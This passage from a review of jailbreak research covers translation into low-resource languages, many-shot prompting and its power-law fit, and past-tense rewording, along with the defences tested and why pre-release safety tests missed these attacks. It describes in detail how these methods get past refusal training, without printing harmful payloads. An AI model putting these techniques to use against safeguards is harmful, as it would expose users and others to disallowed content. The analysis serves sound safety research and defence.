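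Before computing the refusal direction for each language, they dropped the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. The directions therefore describe what refusal looks like in a language when it happens, but are little evidence of how often the model refuses. A model could have one refusal mechanism for all languages and still fail to activate it for most harmful requests in Yoruba.

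Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. It has more native speakers than Polish, about 47 million against 40 million, but far less digital text and software. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures include vague and confused answers. For Belarusian, the paper also gives the rate of harmful replies, which was about 16%.

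Transfer turned out to be a matter of degree. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 1%, but in Tajik only from 92% to 43%. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests did little to any language. To allow for how often the model already complied, Ivanova used the measure

Δ = (compliance after removal − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

which gives the share of the remaining refusals that removing a direction eliminates. Removing the English direction from Belarusian requests gives a Δ close to 1. Removing the Tajik direction from Tajik requests gives 0. If a model almost never refuses in Tajik, the difference between harmful and harmless Tajik requests has little to do with refusal, so the direction computed from it is mostly noise.

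The two sides' findings conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues mostly studied languages with plenty of text, and refusal carried over to them quite well. Yong and colleagues found the same for Italian, Chinese and Arabic. Refusal failed badly in Zulu, Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, which few transfer studies include. Inconsistent use of the label "low-resource" adds to the confusion. Researchers apply it to languages as different as Polish and Guarani, and some papers classify Bengali as low-resource while others classify it as middle-resource.

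Both sides mostly used translations of AdvBench and similar English collections, so the harms they tested do not explain the difference. These translations also provide little evidence about harms that people express in local terms, such as an ethnic slur with no English equivalent.

### Hidden states in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), Oppong, Sahil and colleagues also tried to cover local forms of harm. They had native speakers correct machine translations of an English set of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then rewrote the translations to fit local culture and ways of speaking. They gave both versions to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5.

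The main measurements concern the models' activations at the last token of each prompt. Let r be the average activation for harmful English requests minus the average for harmless ones. Let u be the same difference in, say, Twi. The share of the English signal that Twi retains is

retained = (r · u) / (r · r) × 100%

where the dot stands for the usual product of two vectors. A value of 100% means that harmful intent moves the activations as far along the English refusal direction in Twi as it does in English. Zero means no movement along that direction, and a negative value means movement the opposite way.

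| Literal translations | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept a substantial part of the signal, and native speakers who read the outputs also found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili. The culturally adapted versions gave similar numbers, 27.7% for Swahili in Llama and 4.9% for Twi, so the loss came mainly from the change of language and much less from the local phrasing.

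The retained share equals the cosine of the angle between r and u, multiplied by the ratio of u's length to r's. For Llama, the published cosines imply that u was between 0.48 and 0.59 times as long as r in all four languages. Llama's activations therefore differed between harmful and harmless requests in Twi, but mostly in a direction unrelated to refusing in English. This fits the view of Oppong and colleagues that the models often interpret the content accurately without connecting it to refusal. In one example, Mistral interpreted a harmful request in Swahili accurately and answered it in correct, coherent Swahili.

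Many other outputs had more basic faults. One model copied its Twi prompts or inserted Bible verses, and Qwen2.5 produced garbled Amharic script. Across models and languages, the average probability of starting any standard refusal was about 1%. The researchers acknowledge that this rate may be low partly because some models could hardly write the language.

They also acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, since they did not test what happens when the activations are changed. The Amharic result is especially doubtful because the models split Amharic words into many small fragments. As with harmfulness directions, a difference measured at the last token can reflect how the prompts happen to end.

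The study lacks a comparison language with a moderate amount of text and reliable refusals, and its team writes that no such language exists for models of this size. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues partly fills the gap. In similar Llama and Qwen models, they found that the refusal directions for German, Thai and Chinese were roughly parallel to the English one. The two studies' methods differ too much to compare their numbers directly, but the earlier finding makes it less likely that every language other than English would have scored near zero.

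Together with the interventions, these measurements suggest that refusal breaks down in the least-resourced languages because harmful requests mostly fail to produce the refusal signal. If a researcher adds a refusal signal taken from English, it can still make a model refuse fairly often in Bashkir or Tajik.

### Plain translation on later models

By 2025, translation alone had stopped working on at least two leading hosted models. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, gave six models the AdvBench requests in ten languages. The table shows the share of unsafe replies to plain requests in English and the three languages with the fewest resources.

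| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.7% | 18.7% | 21.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 51.9% | 34.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 44.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 27.7% | 36.2% | 51.2% |

Bengali allows a rough comparison over time, because both studies used the same 520 requests. GPT-4 complied with 13.27% of them in 2023, and GPT-4o later complied with 0.8%. People judged the responses in the first study and GPT-4o judged its own in the second, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a drop. On a second set of 200 requests, GPT-4o complied with 3% to 8% across the ten languages, and Sonnet 4 did slightly worse in English than in most other languages. The December 2025 study of past-tense prompts also found no consistent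 penalty for Hausa on newer models.

Atil and colleagues did not test Zulu, Scots Gaelic or Hmong, so these results may not apply to those languages. The smaller open-weight models were still vulnerable to translated requests in 2025, and anyone can keep running them.

Atil and colleagues also applied two published jailbreak methods in all ten languages, which partly reversed the order of the languages by safety. English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe under one of the two methods. The other method's success rate on GPT-4o differed by about 90 percentage points between the best-protected and worst-protected languages. A model's refusal rate for plain requests in a language is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will resist other attacks in that language.

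The researchers tried two simple defences. One asks the model to check its own reply, and the other uses a small classifier to block the finished reply if it looks harmful. Both could work well, but their effectiveness varied with the language and the model. Unlike a filter for past-tense questions, a filter for translated requests has to recognize harm in the language of the reply.

### Training refusal in several languages

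As with the past tense, developers can add the missing refusal examples to the training data. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how many languages the examples need to cover. They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 that complied with most harmful requests because other people had removed the refusal direction. Their training data contains a refusal and a harmful answer for each harmful request, and training makes the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer.

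The data covers 12 European languages, with 2,889 examples in each. The table gives the average attack success rate on new requests for the six languages with more resources (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and the six with fewer (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

| Languages in training | 8B, more resources | 8B, fewer | 70B, more resources | 70B, fewer |
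|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six with more resources | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

In the models trained only in English, most of the effect carried over to the other eleven languages. This adds to the evidence for transfer between languages, in this case among languages with a fair amount of text.

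The paper concludes that training in English alone is not enough. The larger model's results support this, because it still complied with 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak after English-only training, but with under 2% in both after training in all twelve languages. The smaller model's results don't support it, because the English-only version did better on the six lower-resource languages than the version trained on all twelve.

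Two features of the design make the comparison harder to interpret. The twelve-language mix contained twelve times as many examples as the English one, so some of its advantage at 70B may come from quantity. The models had also learned to refuse before that behavior was removed, and restoring it may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

In separate runs that each trained the smaller model in one language, transfer between languages depended on the direction. The model complied with 35% of requests in English after training in Latvian, but with only 6.2% of requests in Latvian after training in English. That is slightly below the 8.1% it reached in Latvian when trained in Latvian. Transfer also tended to work better between closely related languages such as Polish and Czech.

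The training made the 8B model less likely to reply in the user's language, which mostly affected speakers of the smaller languages. Before training, the model responded to harmful requests in the user's language 91% of the time. This fell to about 68% after training on all twelve languages and 69% after training on English only, which also reduced the rate for Slovak to 23%. The 70B model almost always replied in the right language. An English refusal still withholds the harmful content, but someone who wrote in Slovak may not understand it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with only about 1% of the requests, but it refused nearly all the others in English with one stock sentence.

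Performance on harmless tasks also fell. Krasnodębska and colleagues had a judge model rate short pieces of everyday writing, such as polite requests, from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the six languages with fewer resources, the 70B model's average fell from 4.15 to 3.31 after training in all twelve languages. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge hardly changed, and the paper cites this as evidence that multilingual training need not harm general performance. Because the model only chooses answers on that test, the test can easily miss a decline in writing.

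The paper does not measure over-refusal. This gap is important because all its training examples teach the model to refuse, and training on a few hundred refusals of past-tense requests had been enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse many harmless questions.

Much less work exists on languages with fewer resources than Latvian. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 207 studies of language-model safety and found only 18 that meaningfully tested low-resource languages. It searched only English-language publications, so it may have missed some. Training data for such languages has begun to appear. *AfriGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. It pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, so that a model can learn both from the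 same dataset.

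## Filling the prompt with examples of compliance

Many-shot prompting leaves the request in plain English and puts dozens or hundreds of example exchanges before it, in which an assistant complies with similar requests. The method relies on in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

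If a prompt consists of the three lines "carrot: orange", "leek: green" and "aubergine:", a capable model will very probably continue with "purple". The prompt never asks for a colour, but the first two lines make one more likely than, say, a French translation. People use this ability to show a model a format or a way of sorting documents that would be tedious to describe. More examples often help. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports significant gains on a wide variety of tasks when the number of examples grew from a few to hundreds or thousands.

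In the soup example, the prompt would contain a long invented conversation in which a user asks how to make tomato soup, lentil soup and many others, and an assistant gives a recipe every time. The real question, about leek soup, comes last. Refusal training makes a refusal probable at this point, but each recipe in the conversation makes another recipe more likely.

Early chat models had little room for such a prompt. At the start of 2023, a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, was about 4,000 tokens. By April 2024, some models accepted a million or more, according to Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). The post describes longer inputs as an improvement that looks harmless but has unforeseen consequences.

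### From 5 examples to 256

The post accompanied *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a study by Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic and several universities. They ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023, and used three kinds of test. In the first, they made harmful requests on subjects such as weapons and disinformation. In the second, they asked yes-or-no questions that reveal malevolent traits such as psychopathy. In the third, they asked harmless questions and checked whether the model answered with insults, as the assistant in the examples had done.

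The method did not work with 5 examples on these tests, but it worked consistently with 256. On the harmful requests, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. A separate group within the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Many-shot prompting had a higher attack success rate on Claude 2.0 than any other method in that benchmark.

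The comparison between developers used only the yes-or-no personality questions. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now obsolete, adopt the harmful answers. Those answers contain no information that would help someone commit a crime, so the comparison measures how easily examples override a model's training, not how much dangerous information the model will give out.

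### The power law

The attack success rate is not very informative when attacks almost never work, because a rate of one in a million and a rate of one in a thousand both look like zero on a few hundred requests. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful reply. They found that

average of −log P(harmful reply | n examples) = C × n^(−α) + K

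The left side is the negative log-probability of the harmful reply, averaged over many requests. It is zero if the model is certain to give that reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely, so a lower value means a more effective attack. The symbols on the right are

- n, the number of examples in the prompt;
- C, which sets how high the curve starts;
- α, the exponent, which sets how fast the curve falls as examples accumulate;
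- K, a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses, however many examples the prompt contains.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α. A developer can then judge a repair by whether it raises the intercept or makes the slope shallower.

In an invented case with K = 0 and α = 0.5, the attack counts as effective once the average falls to 1, a typical probability of about 37%. If C is 10, the attacker needs 100 examples, because 10/√100 = 1. If further refusal training doubles C to 20, the attacker needs 400, because 20/√400 = 1. At roughly 270 tokens per example, the prompt grows from about 27,000 tokens to 108,000, which still fits in a million-token context window.

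The same training appears very effective on short prompts. With a single example in the prompt, the typical probability of the harmful reply falls from e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000, to e⁻²⁰, about one in 485 million. A refusal benchmark made of short requests would show only this improvement, although the attack still works with prompts four times as long as it needed before the training.

Changing α or K would have a much larger effect than changing C. If C stayed at 10 and α fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the attacker would need ten billion examples. If K rose to 2, the typical probability could never exceed about 14%.

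This measure is limited because it concerns only one specific reply. A model may be likely to comply in some wording and still give a very low probability to any particular long answer. The curve therefore shows how the attack gains strength, but a point on it doesn't convert directly into an attack success rate.

### Training that moved the starting point

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during Anthropic's ordinary fine-tuning, both supervised and with reinforcement learning. Each method mainly raised the curve's starting point. Neither lowered the exponent, so extra examples still made harmful replies more probable at the same rate.

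The researchers then trained models on the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they built a dataset of harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. For reinforcement learning, they gave a smaller version of Claude 2.0 similar prompts and penalized its harmful replies. Both methods made a harmful reply to a short prompt less likely but left the exponent largely unchanged. Anthropic wrote in its post that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

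The experiments also included prompts whose examples showed good behaviour. After enough supervised training, adding more of these examples no longer made a harmless reply more probable. Training could evidently remove the effect of adding examples, but adding harmful examples still made a harmful reply more probable.

The supervised models' training prompts contained at most ten examples, while the test prompts contained up to about 30. The models failed to generalize to the longer prompts, but this does not show what training on much longer attacks would do. The conclusion that a long enough prompt would eventually succeed depends on extending a fitted line.

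### The link to ordinary in-context learning

Anil and colleagues think that many-shot prompting works by the same mechanism as the vegetable example. Their main evidence is that adding examples produced the same type of curve on harmless tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. They also showed that a simplified mathematical model of how transformers copy patterns produces power laws. If the mechanism is shared, removing the vulnerability may also damage an ability that customers want.

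They compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger ones often had larger exponents and needed fewer examples. In the invented case with C = 10, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the number of examples needed from 100 to about 46. Learning from examples in the prompt would explain this finding too, since larger models are generally better at it and would therefore learn the harmful pattern faster. Wei and colleagues had made a similar argument about encoded requests.

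Factors other than model size also matter. In tests published in 2026, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 63.5% of HarmBench requests after 32 examples, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading commercial models of 2024 and 2025, did so for only about 10%. The three models come from different developers and had different safety training, so the result does not contradict a comparison within one model family.

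A similar curve is fairly weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because several formulas fit the same data about equally well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four of them on seven Gemma and Llama models. The formulas' average errors ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Their own formula treats the model as if it were weighing up which kind of text it is continuing. Suppose the soup model starts with odds of one to a million that the conversation features an assistant that gives out recipes. Suppose also that each example is twice as likely if that is true. Bayes' rule then doubles the odds with every example:

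odds after n examples = starting odds × 2ⁿ

After 20 examples, the odds of compliance are about even. If refusal training lowers the starting odds to one in a trillion, the attacker needs about 40 examples to reach even odds. To stop the attack, training would have to reduce the factor of 2 by which each example multiplies the odds.

Arora and colleagues fitted the full version of this formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction training. The training had lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still made the model behave harmfully. They do not claim to have proved that language models reason in this way, and since other formulas fit equally well, the split between starting odds and learning rate is only one reading of the data. This reading agrees with the finding on Claude 2.0, which came from a different formula and a different developer's model.

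The researchers also experimented on small models trained from scratch on artificial data. Light fine-tuning mostly changed how likely the models were to follow each pattern before seeing examples, and left their knowledge of the patterns intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped bringing back an unwanted pattern. The researchers suggest that instruction training may fail to remove harmful patterns because there is so little of it compared with pretraining.

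### Training on longer attacks

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did flatten the curve over the range they tested, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. The training prompts contained 8 to 49 harmful exchanges, or up to 65 when the behaviour was insulting the user, and each ended with an appropriate reply. The researchers also mixed in ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities.

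Half of the attack prompts used invented markers for the user's and assistant's turns instead of the standard ones. A company that hosts a model can strip the standard markers from a user's message, so that the user can't pass off invented text as earlier turns of the conversation. An attacker would then have to use substitutes, and the training included prompts with those too.

The table shows results for attacks with standard markers. The middle columns give the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified as inappropriate. These shares are for prompts with 48 examples in three of the tests and 28 in the test marked with an asterisk. A negative slope means further examples were still making harmful replies more likely.

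| Test | Before training | After training | Slope after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 44% | 2% | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 1% | 0.010 |
| Harmful requests, third source* | 21% | 4% | 0.002 |
| Insults, same source as training | 96% | 0% | 0.001 |

In three of the four tests, adding examples either had no effect on the likelihood of harmful replies or slightly reduced it. In the first test, adding examples still made harmful replies more likely, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

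The retraining appears to have done little harm to in-context learning. The researchers gave the model strings of ones and zeros labelled "odd" and "even", with no instructions, and it learned the rule from the examples as well as it had before retraining. It also refused fewer harmless requests, and its scores on a standard test of conversation hardly changed. In long harmless conversations, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original model's replies better 53% of the time and the retrained model's 22%. The researchers attributed this to style, since the retrained model explained less and used fewer lists. The labelling task is also a narrow test of in-context learning, which people use for translation, classification and much else.

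They credit their success, where the 2024 study had failed, to the prompts with invented markers. Without those, they report, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Longer training prompts probably helped too. Their tests used no more than 48 examples, a number the training had covered, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on about three times as many. The flat curve is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to resist attacks no longer than those it trained on. It is still unclear whether the resistance extends to longer attacks, because every prompt in the newer study was within 8,192 tokens, while other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000.

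Even without retraining, removing the standard markers almost eliminated harmful answers in the three tests that used harmful requests, but the model still insulted the user in 73% of cases, according to the same judge. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model often failed to understand the invented markers because it was so small. If so, the defence would be weaker on larger models. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the markers shifted the curve but left its slope about the same.

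### Defences that add text to the prompt

A host can also change the prompt instead of the model. Anil and colleagues added text before and after the user's message that warned the model about attempts to override its training. On requests about deception, with 205 examples in the prompt, this cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding demonstrations of refusal at the start of the prompt cut it only to 54%. They did not measure how the warning affected ordinary use. A warning with every message might make the model too cautious about harmless requests, or about the long lists of examples that customers supply for legitimate tasks.

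The effect of a refusal example depends heavily on its position in the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added a single fixed exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. When they placed it at the start of a prompt with 32 harmful examples, the attack still succeeded on 58.0% of HarmBench requests. The rate fell to 42.5% when the exchange was in the middle and to 4.2% when it was at the very end, after the user's real request.

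They then varied the number of harmful examples from 32 to 256. The table shows the highest attack success rate without the added refusal and an upper bound on the rate with it.

| Model | Highest rate, no defence | Limit with added refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% | 2.5% |

Over this range the defence kept the success rate low and stable, even at the lengths where the two newer models were most vulnerable. The size of the improvement is less certain for the small models, because the paper reports conflicting undefended rates for Qwen. The rate at 32 examples is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in the experiment on length, which gives 39.5% at 256 examples.

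The defence barely reduced usefulness in Chen and colleagues' tests. Scores on seven benchmarks, two of them with long inputs, fell by less than one point each, and over-refusal rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. None of the seven specifically tests learning from many examples in the prompt, so the effect on that ability is still unknown. Like a filter, this defence works only where the host controls the prompt.

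Chen and colleagues propose that the attack works because reading harmful examples acts like temporary harmful fine-tuning. They measured the activations for a fixed harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. When one example preceded the request, its activations lay among those of other harmful requests. As the number of examples rose to 16, they moved steadily towards those of harmless requests.

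The measurements fit the idea, but the mathematics gives it weaker support. The paper sets out to explain why the shift grows as the prompt gets longer, but its formula divides the combined effect of the examples by their number, and that average need not grow as similar examples are added. The paper's account of the defence adds the shift from the refusal to the shift from the attack, with no term for position, yet moving the refusal from the start to the end changed the result from 58.0% to 4.2%. A simpler possibility is that the model gives most weight to the exchange just before its reply.

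### Reasoning before the reply

Some models released after Claude 2.0 resisted the attack without any training against it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. In one experiment, the prompt gave the model an arithmetic task and told it to ignore everything between two markers. The researchers filled that space with examples of wrong answers, such as sums that always came to 42.

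Longer lists of examples made the attack more successful, as in earlier work. At any given length, though, the success rate tended towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. In some versions the rate rose slightly before falling, probably because a model that reasoned very briefly couldn't work out the pattern it was supposed to copy.

Many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time on harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues saw no clear benefit from extra reasoning on these requests, which they attribute to ambiguity about which answers break the rules. A general reply about a sensitive subject may or may not count as harmful, whereas the correct answer in the arithmetic task is always clear. The arithmetic results show that reasoning helps a model follow a clear rule despite many contrary examples, but not how much it helps when the rule is vague.

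### Prompt length without harmful examples

A prompt with 256 examples differs from an ordinary question in both length and content. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two by testing Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 requests that the models refused when asked directly, and repeated each experiment with the examples in five different orders.

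They first filled prompts of the same length with about 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. Attack success depended mainly on prompt length and much less on the number of examples. The topic of the examples made no consistent difference, although Anil and colleagues had found that examples from a single unrelated topic did not work. Harmless questions and answers were about as effective as harmful ones, and more effective in the Llama models. Even meaningless filler text could weaken refusal.

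To explain these findings, Kim and colleagues suggest that long stretches of question and answer teach the model a general tendency to respond, and that safety behaviour becomes unreliable in long prompts whatever they contain. The findings do not fit the view that the model simply copies a pattern of compliance with harmful requests. Success typically rose at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, whereas the power law implies a smooth rise.

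The main experiments, however, began every prompt with an instruction meant to make the model misbehave. Under a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, and any weakness appeared mainly near the maximum length. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that long prompts make a hostile instruction more effective, and weaker evidence that length alone defeats refusal.

A comparison with the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B suggests that fine-tuning may have caused the odd result with harmless examples. The pretrained model gave more harmful answers after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as the copying account predicts. The chat version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Meta had reported that its fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 improved resistance to many-shot attacks. That training may have taught the model to react to long runs of harmful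 exchanges without making its refusals reliable in other long prompts, though Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Longer prompts make some models refuse less and others refuse more. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) examined agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate on harmful tasks had fallen from about 80% to 10%, while GPT-4.1-nano's had risen from about 5% to 40%. Performance on both harmless and harmful tasks had already dropped by more than 50% by 100,000 tokens, even in models with context windows of one to two million tokens. An agent with that much context may therefore complete fewer harmful tasks because it completes fewer tasks of any kind.

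## Why tests before release missed these failures

Researchers demonstrated the translation attack on GPT-4, prefilling on Llama 2 and many-shot prompting on Claude 2. All three models came out between March and July 2023, after their developers had tested whether they would comply with harmful requests. The developers' documents give a fairly clear account of which kinds of input those tests covered, but less information about why they left others out.

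### What the developers reported

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. The company's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, disinformation and law. OpenAI also built automatic tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, using prompts meant to elicit each kind of content, and had classifiers and people check the output. The main result was that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

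In a footnote qualifying that result, OpenAI wrote that it had designed, built and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from a US-centric perspective, and that they had "not been robustly tested for multilingual performance". It also mentioned "some evidence" that the measures could generalize to other languages. Its only example of a likely error was an overcautious classifier labeling text as hateful when it isn't hateful in another culture. Readers would not have expected from this that GPT-4 would comply with half of the harmful requests it received in Zulu.

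The footnote counts as a warning only if it came before the failure. OpenAI has revised the card since the launch, and the revised text mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator released later in 2023. The passage about DALL-E 3 deals with a separate problem, so the footnote was probably already there in March 2023. But neither the revised card nor an undated repost of OpenAI's text, which contains the identical footnote, proves this.

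OpenAI had tested GPT-4's abilities in other languages much more thoroughly than its refusals. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company machine-translated MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, into 26 languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English, 78.5% in Swahili, 77.5% in Welsh and 62.0% in Telugu. It beat GPT-3.5's English score in 24 of the 26 languages. OpenAI therefore knew at release that GPT-4 understood many languages in which the company had barely tested refusals. Those are the conditions for mismatched generalization, although the 26 languages did not include Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani.

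More than 350 people red-teamed Meta's Llama 2, meaning that they tried to make the model misbehave. Raters then judged its replies to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, 623 of them conversations of several turns. Meta warned that the limits of this prompt set affected the results. It wrote in *Llama 2* that its red-teaming had "targeted model outputs in English", but included prompts in other languages because these were "a well-known attack vector". The exercise therefore covered requests in Zulu but not harmful answers in Zulu. Meta also cautioned users that the model's performance in languages other than English "remains fragile".

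Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Its announcement, *Claude 2*, describes an internal test on "a large representative set of harmful prompts", which the company scored automatically and regularly checked by hand. On this test, Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. Anthropic added that no model is immune to jailbreaks. A representative set gives a good estimate of how a model behaves in typical use, but if it reflects what people usually send, it will contain hardly any prompts with hundreds of invented exchanges.

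The figures for GPT-4 and Claude 2 both compare a model with its predecessor, and total failures can fall between models while one kind of failure becomes more common. Suppose a developer tests its soup rule with 990 questions in English and ten in Zulu. The old model answers 99 of the English questions with a recipe but, because it reads little Zulu, only two of the Zulu ones. The new model gives ten recipes in English and eight in Zulu. The total falls from 101 to 18, a reduction of 82%, while failures in Zulu quadruple.

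### How long the failures went unreported

How long a failure took to discover depends heavily on the starting date. The count could start when the model that researchers tested was released, or when users could first send that kind of input to a chat model. For translated and past-tense requests, the second date was November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

All four failures also had precedents. In July 2023 Wei and colleagues tested prompts that asked a model to begin its reply in a particular way, a technique similar to prefilling but weaker. Other researchers had mixed languages within a prompt before Yong and colleagues tried plain translation. Anil and colleagues credit two 2023 papers, by Rao and colleagues and by Zeming Wei and colleagues, with attacks that used a few examples of compliance. They also cite a theoretical paper from that year by Wolf and colleagues, which showed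 that if a model uses its prompt to infer what kind of text it is continuing, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of.

Crescendo, a method that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published in April 2024, was the forerunner of past-tense rewording. It leads up to a harmful subject through several innocent-looking questions, and in one of their examples the last question is in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a past-tense question alone was often enough to get past a model's refusal.

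| Failure | Model tested and its release | Input possible from | Public report | Time from each start | Earlier partial finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Llama 2, July 2023 | July 2023 for this model | December 2023 | 5 months from both | Requested openings, July 2023 |
| Translation | GPT-4, June 2023 version | November 2022 | October 2023 | 4 and 10 months | Mixed-language prompts, by 2023 |
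| Many-shot prompting | Claude 2.0, July 2023 | During 2023, as context windows grew | April 2024 | 9 months; up to 15 | A few examples, 2023 |
| Past tense | GPT-4o, May 2024 | November 2022 | July 2024 | 2 and 20 months | One example conversation, April 2024 |

These are publication dates, so the discoveries came somewhat earlier. Anthropic briefed other developers on many-shot prompting before announcing it, and thought others might already have found it. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and two other groups reported similar findings shortly afterwards. Developers may also have known about some of these failures without saying so publicly.

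The ten months for translation is probably too long for another reason. The failure requires a model that can write the language, and the first version of ChatGPT may not have been good enough at Zulu. This limitation doesn't apply to the past tense, which any chat model understands. The two months between GPT-4o's release and the past-tense paper mostly reflect how soon researchers tested a new model, since the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same weakness.

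Past-tense rewording went unreported the longest, although it was the easiest of the four methods to try. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could have done it, without a translator or control over the model's reply. Many-shot prompting in its basic form required access to a programming interface, because the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history. People were already looking for weaknesses in 2022, when Zvi Mowshowitz published a collection of jailbreaks titled *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*.

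### Explanations that the documents support

Developers drew their test prompts from much the same sources as their training prompts. For Llama 2, Meta documented that it collected its roughly 2,000 test prompts using the same safety categories its annotators had used to write training prompts. Its list of question styles for the annotators ended with a catch-all but did not name verb tense, long runs of examples or partly written replies. A style that nobody thought to list could easily be missing from both training and testing.

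The tests of GPT-4 before release probably missed these failures because the test prompts resembled the training prompts. OpenAI took its main set of training prompts from the messages of consenting users, then added prompts from red-teamers, other datasets and its own models. It wrote that its automatic tests covered content areas it considered high-risk and areas it was "further targeting for model mitigations", so training and testing shared topics. They probably also shared ways of asking, but this is an inference, because OpenAI did not publish either set of prompts.

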